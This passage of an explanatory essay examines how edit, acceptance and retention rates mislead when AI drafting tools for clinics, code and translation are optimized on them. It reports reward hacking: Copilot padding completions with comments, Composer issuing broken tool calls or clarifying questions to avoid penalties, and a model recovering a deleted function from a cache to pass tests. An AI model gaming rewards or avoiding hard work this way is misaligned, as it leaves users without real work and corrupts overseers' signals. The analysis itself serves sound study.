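# When AI drafting tools are optimized to be edited less: Goodhart effects in edit rates and training on edits

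## What an edit rate measures and why it can mislead once it is a target

An edit rate measures how much a person changes an AI system's draft before using it. Programmers now routinely accept or reject suggested code, translators correct machine translations, and doctors sign visit notes that a model wrote from a recording of the appointment. The software can easily log the difference between the draft and the final text, so companies and hospitals use it to judge the drafts, and some developers train models on it. Researchers use it too. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients from 2023 to 2025, and lists edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, among the common metrics.

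A low edit rate is a proxy for draft quality, which is harder to measure. It is somewhat informative because reviewers do fix bad drafts. It tends to become less informative once people or training algorithms optimize for it, a pattern that economists and AI researchers call Goodhart's law.

Suppose a patient asks whether to keep taking a blood-pressure tablet before a minor operation, and a nurse sends the AI-drafted reply unchanged. The advice may be correct. The wording may happen to suit her, where a colleague would have rewritten the greeting and cut the second paragraph. Or the draft may tell the patient to stop a tablet she should keep taking, and the nurse, on her fortieth message of the day, did not notice. The log records zero changes in every case. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss of information in the scores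 that developers use to train language models. A flawed score can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same mark, and optimizing the score then does not favor the valid one.

### The measures

The unedited rate is the share of drafts that the reviewer uses exactly as the model wrote them. The acceptance rate, which comes mostly from code editors, is the share of displayed suggestions that the user accepts, even if the user changes them later. Retention is how much accepted text remains at a later check or in the final document.

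Sources define their measures differently, so the same term can refer to different things. *Send to which account?* (2025), on a system that keeps scammers talking, defines "human acceptance rate" as the share of reviewed messages that operators accept without modification, which is an unedited rate. For the messages that operators did change, it also reports the average Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The differences between measures are clearer in code completion. GitHub's *The road to better completions* lists a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters" as separate gains from a new model for its Copilot assistant. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared acceptance with several measures of how long accepted code persisted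 and found, to its authors' surprise, that acceptance tracked programmers' own reports of their productivity better than those measures did.

The choice of measure can change how heavily edited AI drafts appear. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The vendor calculated retention as one minus the number of word-level edits divided by the number of words in the final note. In the 960 notes with usable data, the median share of words changed was 9%, but only 14.9% of the notes went unedited. Dividing by the length of the final note can also make cuts score higher than additions of the same size. A physician who cuts a 300-word draft to 100 words makes 200 edits and scores 200% changed, while one who expands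 a 100-word draft to 300 words also makes 200 edits but scores 67%.

All these measures leave out the catch rate, the probability that a reviewer notices and corrects an error in the draft. Errors that remain after review, called retained errors, are the ones that reach the patient or the production server. A log of edits is not enough to calculate the catch rate, because that also requires knowing which errors the drafts contained before review.

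### A simple model

Let *e* be the share of drafts with a consequential error, *d* the catch rate, and *s* the chance that the reviewer makes a purely stylistic edit. Assume that the three are independent. A draft goes unedited only if the reviewer makes no stylistic edit, which has probability 1 − *s*, and corrects no error, which has probability 1 − *ed*. So

unedited rate = (1 − *s*)(1 − *ed*)

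retained-error rate = *e*(1 − *d*)

The second formula does not contain *s* because rewording the greeting does not correct a wrong dose. Suppose one draft in ten has a consequential error, reviewers catch 60% of these errors, and they make a stylistic edit to half of all drafts.

| Situation | *e* | *d* | *s* | Unedited rate | Retained-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 47% | 4% |
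| Half as many errors | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 48.5% | 2% |
| Half the catch rate | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 48.5% | 7% |
| Fewer stylistic edits | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 65.8% | 4% |

Halving the model's error rate and halving the reviewers' catch rate both raise the unedited rate from 47% to 48.5%, but the first halves retained errors and the second nearly doubles them. No amount of data on how many drafts go unedited would distinguish the two changes, because *e* and *d* enter the formula only as a product. The starting figure of 47% is ambiguous for the same reason. Errors in 20% of drafts and a catch rate of 30% would also produce it, but the retained-error rate would then be 14%.

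Matching the reviewer's style raises the share of drafts left unedited far more than improving accuracy does. Cutting stylistic edits from half of drafts to 30% adds almost 19 percentage points to that share and leaves retained errors unchanged. From the same starting point, a model that never made an error would reach only 50%, while one that made as many errors as before but needed no stylistic edits would reach 94%. A team that wants to raise the share by the end of the quarter will see tone and formatting as the obvious things to work on.

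The unedited rate equals the share of correct drafts in one special case, when *s* is 0 and *d* is 1. Reviewers then never edit for style and never miss an error, so the formula reduces to 1 − *e*. Some research on learning from edits comes close to assuming this. In *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) record a 1 when an editor modifies an answer and a 0 when the editor confirms it. They take a modification to mean that the model failed and a confirmation to mean that the answer was already correct. They define the editor as a more capable process than the model, possibly an expert or a stronger AI system, so the assumption is reasonable in their setting, but it is much less reasonable for a nurse with forty messages to clear.

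### What the independence assumption leaves out

Editing for style probably helps reviewers catch errors, because a reviewer who rewords a sentence has to read it and may notice a wrong dose. Suppose that cutting stylistic edits to 30% also lowers the catch rate from 60% to 50%. The unedited rate then climbs to 66.5%, but retained errors rise from 4% to 5%, so the change is harmful even though it looked harmless in the table. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of researchers revising scientific abstracts, found that they made substantially fewer edits to AI-generated text, and that less experienced authors took its fluency for quality. This is some evidence that style affects attention, but the study counted edits and did not measure missed errors.

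Reviewers also differ widely in how much they edit. In the Davis pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. If light editors also miss more errors, unedited drafts contain errors more often than the averages imply. For example, two reviewers might have equal workloads, where one catches 90% of errors and makes stylistic edits to 80% of drafts, and the other catches 30% and makes stylistic edits to 20%. On average, they still catch 60% of errors and make stylistic edits to 50% of drafts, as in the original example, and the overall retained-error rate is still 4%. But most of the unedited drafts come from the less careful reviewer, and about 6% of unedited drafts contain an error, up from 4.3% in the original example. A developer who collected unedited drafts as examples of good work would collect those errors too.

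The catch rate also varies by type of error. Checking by people can be very effective. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes from speech recognition. The same review warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is absent. Omissions were the most common fault that Taylor and colleagues recorded at Davis. They appeared in 18% of the 356 drafts that physicians rated, compared with 11.5% for invented content. The physicians rated drafts from their own visits, so the count excludes any omissions they overlooked.

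The model also sorts edits into only two kinds, style changes and corrections of consequential errors, but real edits are more varied. Some people do edit mainly for voice. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) studied people who revised AI drafts to match their personal style, and only three participants said they would use such drafts unedited. Clinicians seem to be different. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they changed clinical facts far more often than language style. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports interviews with 30 clinicians at another California hospital system, who cited accuracy, legal liability and billing requirements. An *s* of 0.5 may therefore be too high for clinic notes if it covers only taste. It would also have to include small factual refinements and billing language,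 some of which an AI model can learn to anticipate without becoming any safer.

Editing also doesn't always improve a draft. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tracked people who made about 300 edit actions per abstract on average, and found no improvement in final quality. Editors repaired the weakest passages but tended to make the best ones worse. An edit rate, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of a draft's quality.

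### Goodhart's law and its four variants

So far nobody in the example has tried to raise the unedited rate. The British economist Charles Goodhart described what tends to happen when people try to control a measure. Writing about UK monetary policy in 1975, he observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997 (*Goodhart's Law*, FORRT's glossary of open-science terms). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen.

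The regressional variant comes from noise. If a proxy equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. A hospital might test ten drafting prompts on 200 messages each and keep the one with the highest unedited rate. At rates near 47%, chance alone gives each result a standard error of about 3.5 points, more than twice the 1.5-point gain from halving the errors in the drafts. The winning prompt may have had a rushed group of reviewers. The hospital would need almost 9,000 drafts per prompt for a true difference of 1.5 points to be twice its standard error.

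How much harm such selection does depends on how the discrepancy between proxy and goal is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the proxy is the sum of the goal and the discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, selecting on the proxy still helps, but less than the scores suggest. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers, and choosing the best score does harm.

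In the extremal variant, optimization pushes outputs into a range where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a model can produce three outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 0.49 each and true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4. The proxy, which mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature, scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common outputs correctly, but when it is maximized, the model produces the third output every time and average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.40. Among patient messages, a draft that said only "please call the clinic about this" could be such an output. It is rare at first and contains nothing to correct, but it leaves the patient's question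 unanswered.

The causal variant arises when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but making an answer longer does not make it informative. Something similar could happen with stock phrases. Drafts for routine requests use stock phrases, and they need few edits because the requests are easy. If a developer then adds those phrases to drafts about difficult cases, edits may fall while errors remain. Manheim and Garrabrant also include direct manipulation of the metric in this variant, such as a teacher changing grades. An interface that puts "send" one click away and "edit" four clicks away would similarly inflate the share of drafts sent unedited.

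The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. A vendor whose contract pays a bonus for unedited drafts has a reason to produce bland ones. Reviewers whose managers treat edits as wasted time can send the draft unchanged and put the correction in a second message, which the log does not count as an edit. The model itself could in principle be the second party. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models it tested in 2022 as too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, but warned that later models might. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulation of the evaluator among the forms of misbehaviour that optimization can produce in large models.

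*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to two of these four categories, arguing that the adversarial class is too broad to be of much use and that selection for noise does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, since regressional effects appear whenever anyone chooses by an imperfect measure. Separating noise from the other categories is still useful for edit rates, because a larger sample or a second test on fresh drafts corrects for much of the noise but not for stock phrases or a badly placed button.

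### Choosing by the metric and training on it

A product team can optimize for a low edit rate without modifying a model, by trying several prompts or comparing two model versions and keeping whichever one reviewers edit less. Such choices can affect how people use the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that prompt refinements raised the use of AI drafts from 12% to 20% at a large New York health system.

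Training applies the pressure to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine what it writes. Three methods recur in work on edits.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given texts. With edit data, these texts are the reviewers' final versions, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each final version more likely in response to the same request.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour one text in a pair over the other. For training on edits, the natural pair is the reviewer's edited version as the better text and the model's draft as the worse one.

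In reinforcement learning (RL), a model produces outputs, the outputs are scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can include a penalty for edit cost, which measures how much the reviewer changed. It can also come from a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Training can change drafts more than a search through prompts can, because it can lead the model to commonly write kinds of drafts that it almost never wrote before. Colleagues can also read a changed prompt, whereas changed weights are hard to interpret. But choosing by the metric can still be unsafe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares weight updates, selection among outputs and prompt revision as ways of exploiting the same flaw in a score. In one production system, a revised prompt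 raised the pass rate for explanation quality, as scored by an AI judge, from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects had not changed. In an artificial example with five possible outputs, the flaw affects the score of the most common one. A limited adjustment, standing in for a change of prompt, raises the score from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality drops from 0.31 to 0.04. The risk depends on how close the flaw is to what the model already does, and it is very close for an unedited rate that rises when reviewers relax.

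Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained model scores well on its reward in a way its designers did not want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, notes that a learned reward may fit the observed preferences well and still be a poor target, because optimization changes which outputs the model produces. This requires no intent in the model, whether a team trains on the metric or uses it to choose between options. Suppose two prompts differ only in how confidently the drafts state a dose, and reviewers check confident doses less often. The confident prompt gets fewer edits, so the team keeps it, though nobody wanted to hide errors. A training algorithm can produce the same result through many small adjustments, each favouring whatever reviewers left alone. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion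 from earlier studies of reward hacking, which is that the gap between proxy and goal widens as optimization pressure increases and is a property of the proxy, regardless of the optimizer's intent.

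## Code editors: GitHub Copilot and Cursor trained on accepted suggestions

When a programmer pauses while typing, a code-completion tool shows a suggested continuation in grey text. The programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to reject it, so the tool's maker can collect feedback on every suggestion with almost no effort. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary behind Copilot, and Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, have both described what happened when they optimized for such reactions.

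### From acceptance rate to retained characters

GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. In October 2025, when describing a new completion model, GitHub wrote that focusing heavily on this rate could favour many short, simple suggestions.

For example, suppose Copilot is completing a ten-line function and gets each line right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the programmer accepts only code that is entirely right. The programmer will accept the first line alone 90% of the time, but the whole function only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time, even though the longer suggestion saves far more typing.

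Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested for this bias in *When to Show a Suggestion?* They trained a model to predict acceptance from the Copilot logs of 535 programmers at Microsoft. They then cut off known solutions to 164 Python problems after every possible token (a word or part of one) and used the model to rank the resulting fragments. Every fragment was correct as far as it went, so the ideal choice was the complete solution. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the top-ranked fragment ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and for at least 40 it was a single token. The model was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with, so some of the bias could come from the data.

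GitHub responded by also optimizing for accepted and retained characters, the amount of suggested text that programmers accept and keep. In the example, this metric favors the whole function instead of the single line. At 40 characters a line, the function yields about 140 accepted characters on average, and the single line yields 36. Acceptance is still the better measure in one respect, since *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* found that it matched programmers' own sense of productivity more closely than the persistence of accepted text did.

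Codeium, a competitor, had proposed a similar metric. Its *The Golden Metrics* recommends "characters per opportunity", the number of accepted characters divided by the number of times the tool could have made a suggestion. A tool therefore scores lower if it makes no suggestion, responds too slowly or offers only fragments. Codeium argued that nobody could raise this number substantially by cutting corners. But any count of characters rewards padding, which soon became a problem for GitHub.

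### Comments as padding

GitHub finished training its model with reinforcement learning on three criteria: quality (valid code in the project's style), relevance (staying on task), and helpfulness (saving the programmer effort and using modern interfaces). An early version over-optimized for longer completions and filled them with comments, which are explanatory notes that the computer ignores. GitHub called this reward hacking and added limits on comments and a penalty for unnecessary ones.

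GitHub did not say which part of the reward favoured length, or whether the reward included acceptances. Two months earlier, in *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model*, GitHub had announced that reinforcement learning improved relevance "based on your feedback", which could mean clicks, ratings or written complaints. These statements don't establish that the new character count caused the comments, though it would have encouraged them. A comment cannot break the build, and a programmer who wants the line of code below it will often accept both. Three 40-character comments above one 40-character line of code quadruple the retained characters if the programmer leaves them in.

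With the finished model, retained characters rose 20% and the acceptance rate rose 12%, so if Copilot showed as many suggestions as before, the average accepted suggestion left about 7% more text in the file. Some of the gain may have come from speed, because the new model also had 35% lower latency. At Codeium, a larger model raised the acceptance rate by several percentage points, but so many suggestions arrived after the programmer had moved on that the total benefit disappeared until engineers made the model faster.

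Alongside these metrics, GitHub inserted completions into real projects and measured how often the code still built and passed its tests. A separate language model graded completions. Developers inside the company compared models in their daily work, and language experts helped judge quality. Finally, GitHub ran A/B tests, which give different users different versions, and shipped a model only if it brought statistically significant improvements.

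The build-and-test check is the most informative of these about errors because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the code, although it can only find errors that the tests cover. The language-model grader is a weaker check because it scored quality, relevance and helpfulness, the same criteria used in the reward. If a criterion was flawed, the model would learn to exploit the flaw, and the grader might well give the result a high score. GitHub said it planned to refine its rewards for build and test success.

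### Raising the rate by showing less

Withholding suggestions that programmers would probably reject also raises the acceptance rate. Mozannar and colleagues calculated what such a filter would have done to past Copilot sessions. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Programmers had originally accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. The filter would have shown 47 of those 100 and hidden about 4.6 that programmers had accepted, leaving roughly 18 acceptances out of 47, or 38%. (Mozannar and colleagues report 45.6%, which they call a probable overestimate. Their formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.) The acceptance rate would have risen by more than two thirds, while programmers would have accepted a fifth fewer suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law as a reason not to take such a gain as proof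 of higher productivity.

Something similar happened in several product releases. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) reports A/B results for three versions of a GitHub model that proposes changes to existing code. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports comparable figures for Cursor's completion model, Tab. Multiplying the change in suggestions shown by the change in acceptance rate gives a rough estimate of how many more suggestions users accepted, assuming that both groups in each test did the same amount of coding.

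| Release in 2025 | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot next edits, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edits, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edits, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Only the April release clearly led to more accepted suggestions. After the other three, users accepted about as many as before and rejected far fewer. That may still be an improvement, since developers had complained to GitHub about too many suggestions, and the rate at which they hid suggestions fell with each release. But these higher acceptance rates are poor evidence that the accepted code got better.

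GitHub used grades from a large reasoning model, rather than clicks, as the reward for its next-edit model. GitHub's staff kept updating the grading criteria as they found new kinds of unhelpful edit. One criterion was that the displayed change should be easy to read. This could help programmers find mistakes, or just make them more willing to press Tab to accept a suggestion.

GitHub has since made the amount of help a setting. Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026), in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, describe a model with low, medium and high levels. To train it, they sampled several responses to each prompt, kept only the high-quality ones, and sorted these by edit distance, which here measures how much the suggestion changes the code. Training uses both large and small edits, so it doesn't reward a model for always making its suggestions longer or shorter.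 The setting is part of a single model that replaced three specialized ones. VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (2026) explains that the old system always tried the completion model first, even when it would have been better to rewrite a word than extend it. GitHub's developers were still working on the reward in late 2026, and VS Code's *Technical report on the unified GitHub Copilot inline suggestions model* (2026) lists grader design among the main topics of the full account.

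### Cursor Tab's reward

Cursor trains Tab on acceptances directly. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and for each one it can either make a suggestion or stay silent. In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues use to explain the method, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing a suggestion has an expected reward of

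0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when *p*, its chance of being accepted, is above 25%. A model that maximizes the reward will therefore show only suggestions above that threshold. A company that prefers another threshold *t* can set the reward to 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection.

Cursor adjusts the model with a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Its central formula is

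∇*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*) ∇ log π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*)]

Here *J* is the average reward, θ is the model's weights, *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is what the model does, *R* is the resulting reward, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model does *a* in state *s*. In this simplified scheme, each update makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The average must be taken over the current model's own suggestions, because data from an older version would give the wrong direction for the update. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. Releasing a version and collecting reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

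The choice of 25% is a judgement about how distracting bad suggestions are. Mozannar and colleagues show how one could derive a threshold from programmers' time. Let *V* be the time to check a suggestion, *W* the time to write the code by hand and *E* the time to edit the suggestion after accepting it. Ignoring delays in generating it, a suggestion saves time on average only if

*p* > *V* / (*W* − *E*)

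If checking takes five seconds and an accepted suggestion saves twenty, the threshold is 25%. If the programmer only glances at the code for one second, the threshold falls to 5%. The formula includes the time until the code is written but not the harm from bugs that appear later, so careless checking makes more suggestions look worth showing.

Tab's threshold has the same limitation because it is based on acceptance, not correctness. Suppose a programmer is writing code to look up a customer's record. One suggestion takes four lines and handles a missing record. Another takes one line and crashes if the record is missing. If programmers accept the first 40% of the time and the second 60%, the expected rewards are 0.15 and 0.35, and training makes the faulty version more likely.

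Cursor's real reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the file to make another. Accounting for size can correct the simplified reward's severe bias towards fragments. Under the simplified reward, ten separate lines, each with a 90% chance of acceptance, would earn 6.5 in total, while the same ten lines shown as one function would earn 0.1. But the size of a suggestion doesn't indicate whether it handles a missing record.

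Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In a smaller study by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they were doing at each suggestion, such as thinking about their code or looking something up. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%. A model trained on acceptances therefore partly learns when people are receptive, which helps with timing suggestions but adds little information about whether the code works.

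### Composer and two ways to avoid a penalty

Composer is Cursor's model for larger tasks. It reads files, runs commands and edits code throughout a project, so no single press of Tab shows that the user accepted its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on users' reactions. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, which reproduce the computer well but not the person giving the instructions. Cursor instead collects billions of tokens from real sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then checks the new version for regressions on tests including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

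In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits persisted in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes how Cursor measures such things when it tests changes to the software around its models. Its "Keep Rate" is the fraction of the model's changes that remain in the code after fixed intervals. A second language model checks the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. Heule and Katz regard moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and pasting in a stack trace (the report a program prints when it crashes) as a reliable sign of failure. The second inference seems safer, since users also move on when they haven't noticed a bug.

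Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a successful edit earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns −1. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its expected reward is 2*p* − 1, which is 0.8 on an easy task with *p* = 0.9 and −0.6 on a hard task with *p* = 0.2. An example with a broken call is discarded and has no effect on training, which in this setting amounts to a reward of 0. A broken call therefore has a higher expected reward than a real attempt whenever *p* is below 0.5.

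The model could learn to make broken calls without planning to, although Jackson and colleagues describe them as deliberate. Each failure makes attempts at similar tasks less likely. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so other outputs become more likely, and nothing in training lowers the probability of broken calls again. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success is again the better choice.

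In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for bad code by not editing. It started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. As before, an edit with success probability *p* has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, while a question earns 0. Cursor could not treat every question as a failure, because asking is the right response to an ambiguous request. A smaller penalty, such as 0.4 per question, would make editing worthwhile whenever 2*p* − 1 is greater than −0.4, or *p* is above 30%. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the actual reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the share stabilized, but did not publish the new formula.

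A reward of zero for doing nothing is useful in Tab, where programmers haven't asked for anything and it is often best to suggest nothing. In Composer, where the user has made a request, the same reward lets the model avoid difficult work.

A model can also raise the share of its edits that persist by avoiding hard requests. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and 40 are hard, and 95% of edits persist on the easy ones but only 50% on the hard ones. Overall, 77% of edits persist. If the model responds to every hard request with a question instead of an edit, the figure rises to 95%, but users get 20 fewer lasting edits. Persistence rates therefore need to be read together with the share of requests that lead to an edit.

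### Are users harder to fool than a benchmark?

Jackson and colleagues think real-time training makes reward hacking more likely but easier to catch, because users who need working software will object when a model cheats, whereas a simulation just gives it a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but it is uncertain whether the reward captures that.

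Their argument is persuasive for some failures. When Cursor introduced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it described training tasks in which it removed a feature from a project and rewarded the model for rebuilding it, using automated tests to check the result. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. This trick would be useless in ordinary work, because a customer who asks for a new feature has no deleted original to recover. Customers will also notice if the program crashes as soon as they run it.

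But both of Composer's earlier hacks arose during training on real users. Demanding users only help if their complaints affect the reward. Someone who received a broken tool call probably wasn't fooled, but Cursor discarded the example, so their annoyance didn't count. The clarifying questions likewise exploited how Cursor turned behaviour into a score.

Both hacks were also easy to detect, since a company can count invalid tool calls and Cursor was already plotting how often Composer made edits. A hidden bug wouldn't show up in these metrics, because the user keeps the edit and moves on. Suppose that a faulty edit earns −1 if the user notices the error and 1 otherwise. If users notice the error with probability *d*, the expected reward is 1 − 2*d*. An error that users catch 90% of the time earns −0.8 on average, and one that they catch 20% of the time earns 0.6. Training on these rewards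 would discourage errors that users usually notice and reinforce those they usually miss. This is a prediction from the incentives, and Cursor's reports contain no evidence either way on whether Composer's hidden errors increased.

Timing makes the problem worse because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while many bugs take much longer to appear. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) describes a change that the coding agent Devin made to Firecrawl, a popular open-source project. The new code used an undefined variable and would crash whenever it ran. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. An undefined constant that Copilot introduced into an Intel project lasted more than three weeks. Neither case involved Composer, but a system that judged these edits after an hour would probably have counted both as successes.

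Cursor expects feedback to become rarer and clearer as its agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should help with errors that show up in the result, but it won't help much with code that fails silently. The most common problem Liu and colleagues found was overly broad exception handling, in which a program catches every kind of error, sometimes without reporting it. In the archiving tool ArchiveBox, for example, Claude Code wrote a routine that ignored any failure to load a data file. Someone corrected it within hours. Such code produces fewer stack traces for users to paste into the chat, so a reward based on complaints could favour it. Human programmers also write code like this, so its frequency doesn't prove that training caused it.

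### Defects in code that people kept

Liu and colleagues provide the largest count of problems that get past review. They ran automated code checkers on files before and after 302,579 AI-written commits (recorded changes) in 6,299 public projects. The commits introduced 484,366 problems. About 89% were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, 6% were likely errors, and about 5% were security issues. The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added more errors and security issues than they removed, with about 1.5 new security issues for each one fixed.

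Of the problems that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those older than nine months. The comparison is rough because these are different sets of commits, but it is consistent with maintainers fixing most problems early and rarely returning to the rest. Two of the researchers examined a sample of the checkers' reports by hand and found that about 86% were real problems. The study has no comparison group of human-written commits, so it can show that many defects persist in AI-written code but not that there are more of them than in human-written code.

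*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) compares how often people later change code written by AI agents and by humans. It followed almost 649,000 lines from 2,794 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that a project's maintainers can merge. By the end of 2025, people had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the humans', with every pull request weighted equally. Within the same project, agent-written lines changed at a 17% lower rate. There was no difference in the first two weeks, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when every line counted equally, because a few huge pull requests then dominated the results.

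Agent-written code therefore did at least as well as human-written code on a retention metric. Rahman and colleagues point out that the code may still have defects that nobody has noticed yet, so they looked at why people eventually changed it. If defects in agent-written code were surfacing late, bug fixes should make up a larger share of the later changes to it than to human-written code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agent-written code and 32.5% of those that modified human-written code, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some evidence against the idea that AI-written code persists only because its errors are well hidden, but it covers only bugs found by December 2025.

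*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found similar results. It traced bugs to the merged pull requests that introduced them, and found a statistically significant difference between agents and humans in only one of the quarters it examined. The proportion of agents' pull requests that introduced bugs also declined over time. This could be because models improved or because reviewers learned where agents tend to go wrong.

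The results of Rahman and colleagues also suggest that persistence is a noisy reward even when nobody is trying to game it, because it depends partly on where the code is placed. The most common reason for changing agent-written code was to improve or extend it, which accounted for 38.3% of the modifying commits. Good code may therefore disappear within a week if it is in an active part of a project, while bad code may stay for years in a part that people rarely edit. A simple predictor based on a file's size and recent history was better at forecasting whether someone would change the file than models that used the words in its code. It scored 0.78, against 0.70 for the best of those models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

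It is also unclear how carefully developers review the code they leave unchanged. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) found that 58% of 7,581 pull requests written by Copilot involved no human intervention. When developers did intervene, they typically went through only two rounds with the agent, often with small, specific requests. Developers may have read some of the untouched pull requests carefully and found nothing to correct, and they may not have read others at all.

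## Machine translation: edit distance as a quality score, a pay rate and a training signal

Translators were correcting machine-made drafts for a living long before programmers had Copilot. They call this work post-editing, and it is now a large part of the trade. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025*, both translation companies and freelancers reported using machine translation in more than half of their professional translation work. A post-editor sees the original sentence beside the draft and changes the draft where necessary. Translators for *LangMark* (2025), a dataset of corrected translations, were told to produce accurate text with approved terms and the right tone.

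### HTER

The standard measure of post-editing is the human-targeted translation edit rate, or HTER, which Snover, Dorr and colleagues introduced in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (2006):

HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected text

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words. Older scores compared the draft with an independent human translation, so a system lost points for using different but equally good words. HTER compares the draft with a corrected version of itself, which removes much of that penalty.

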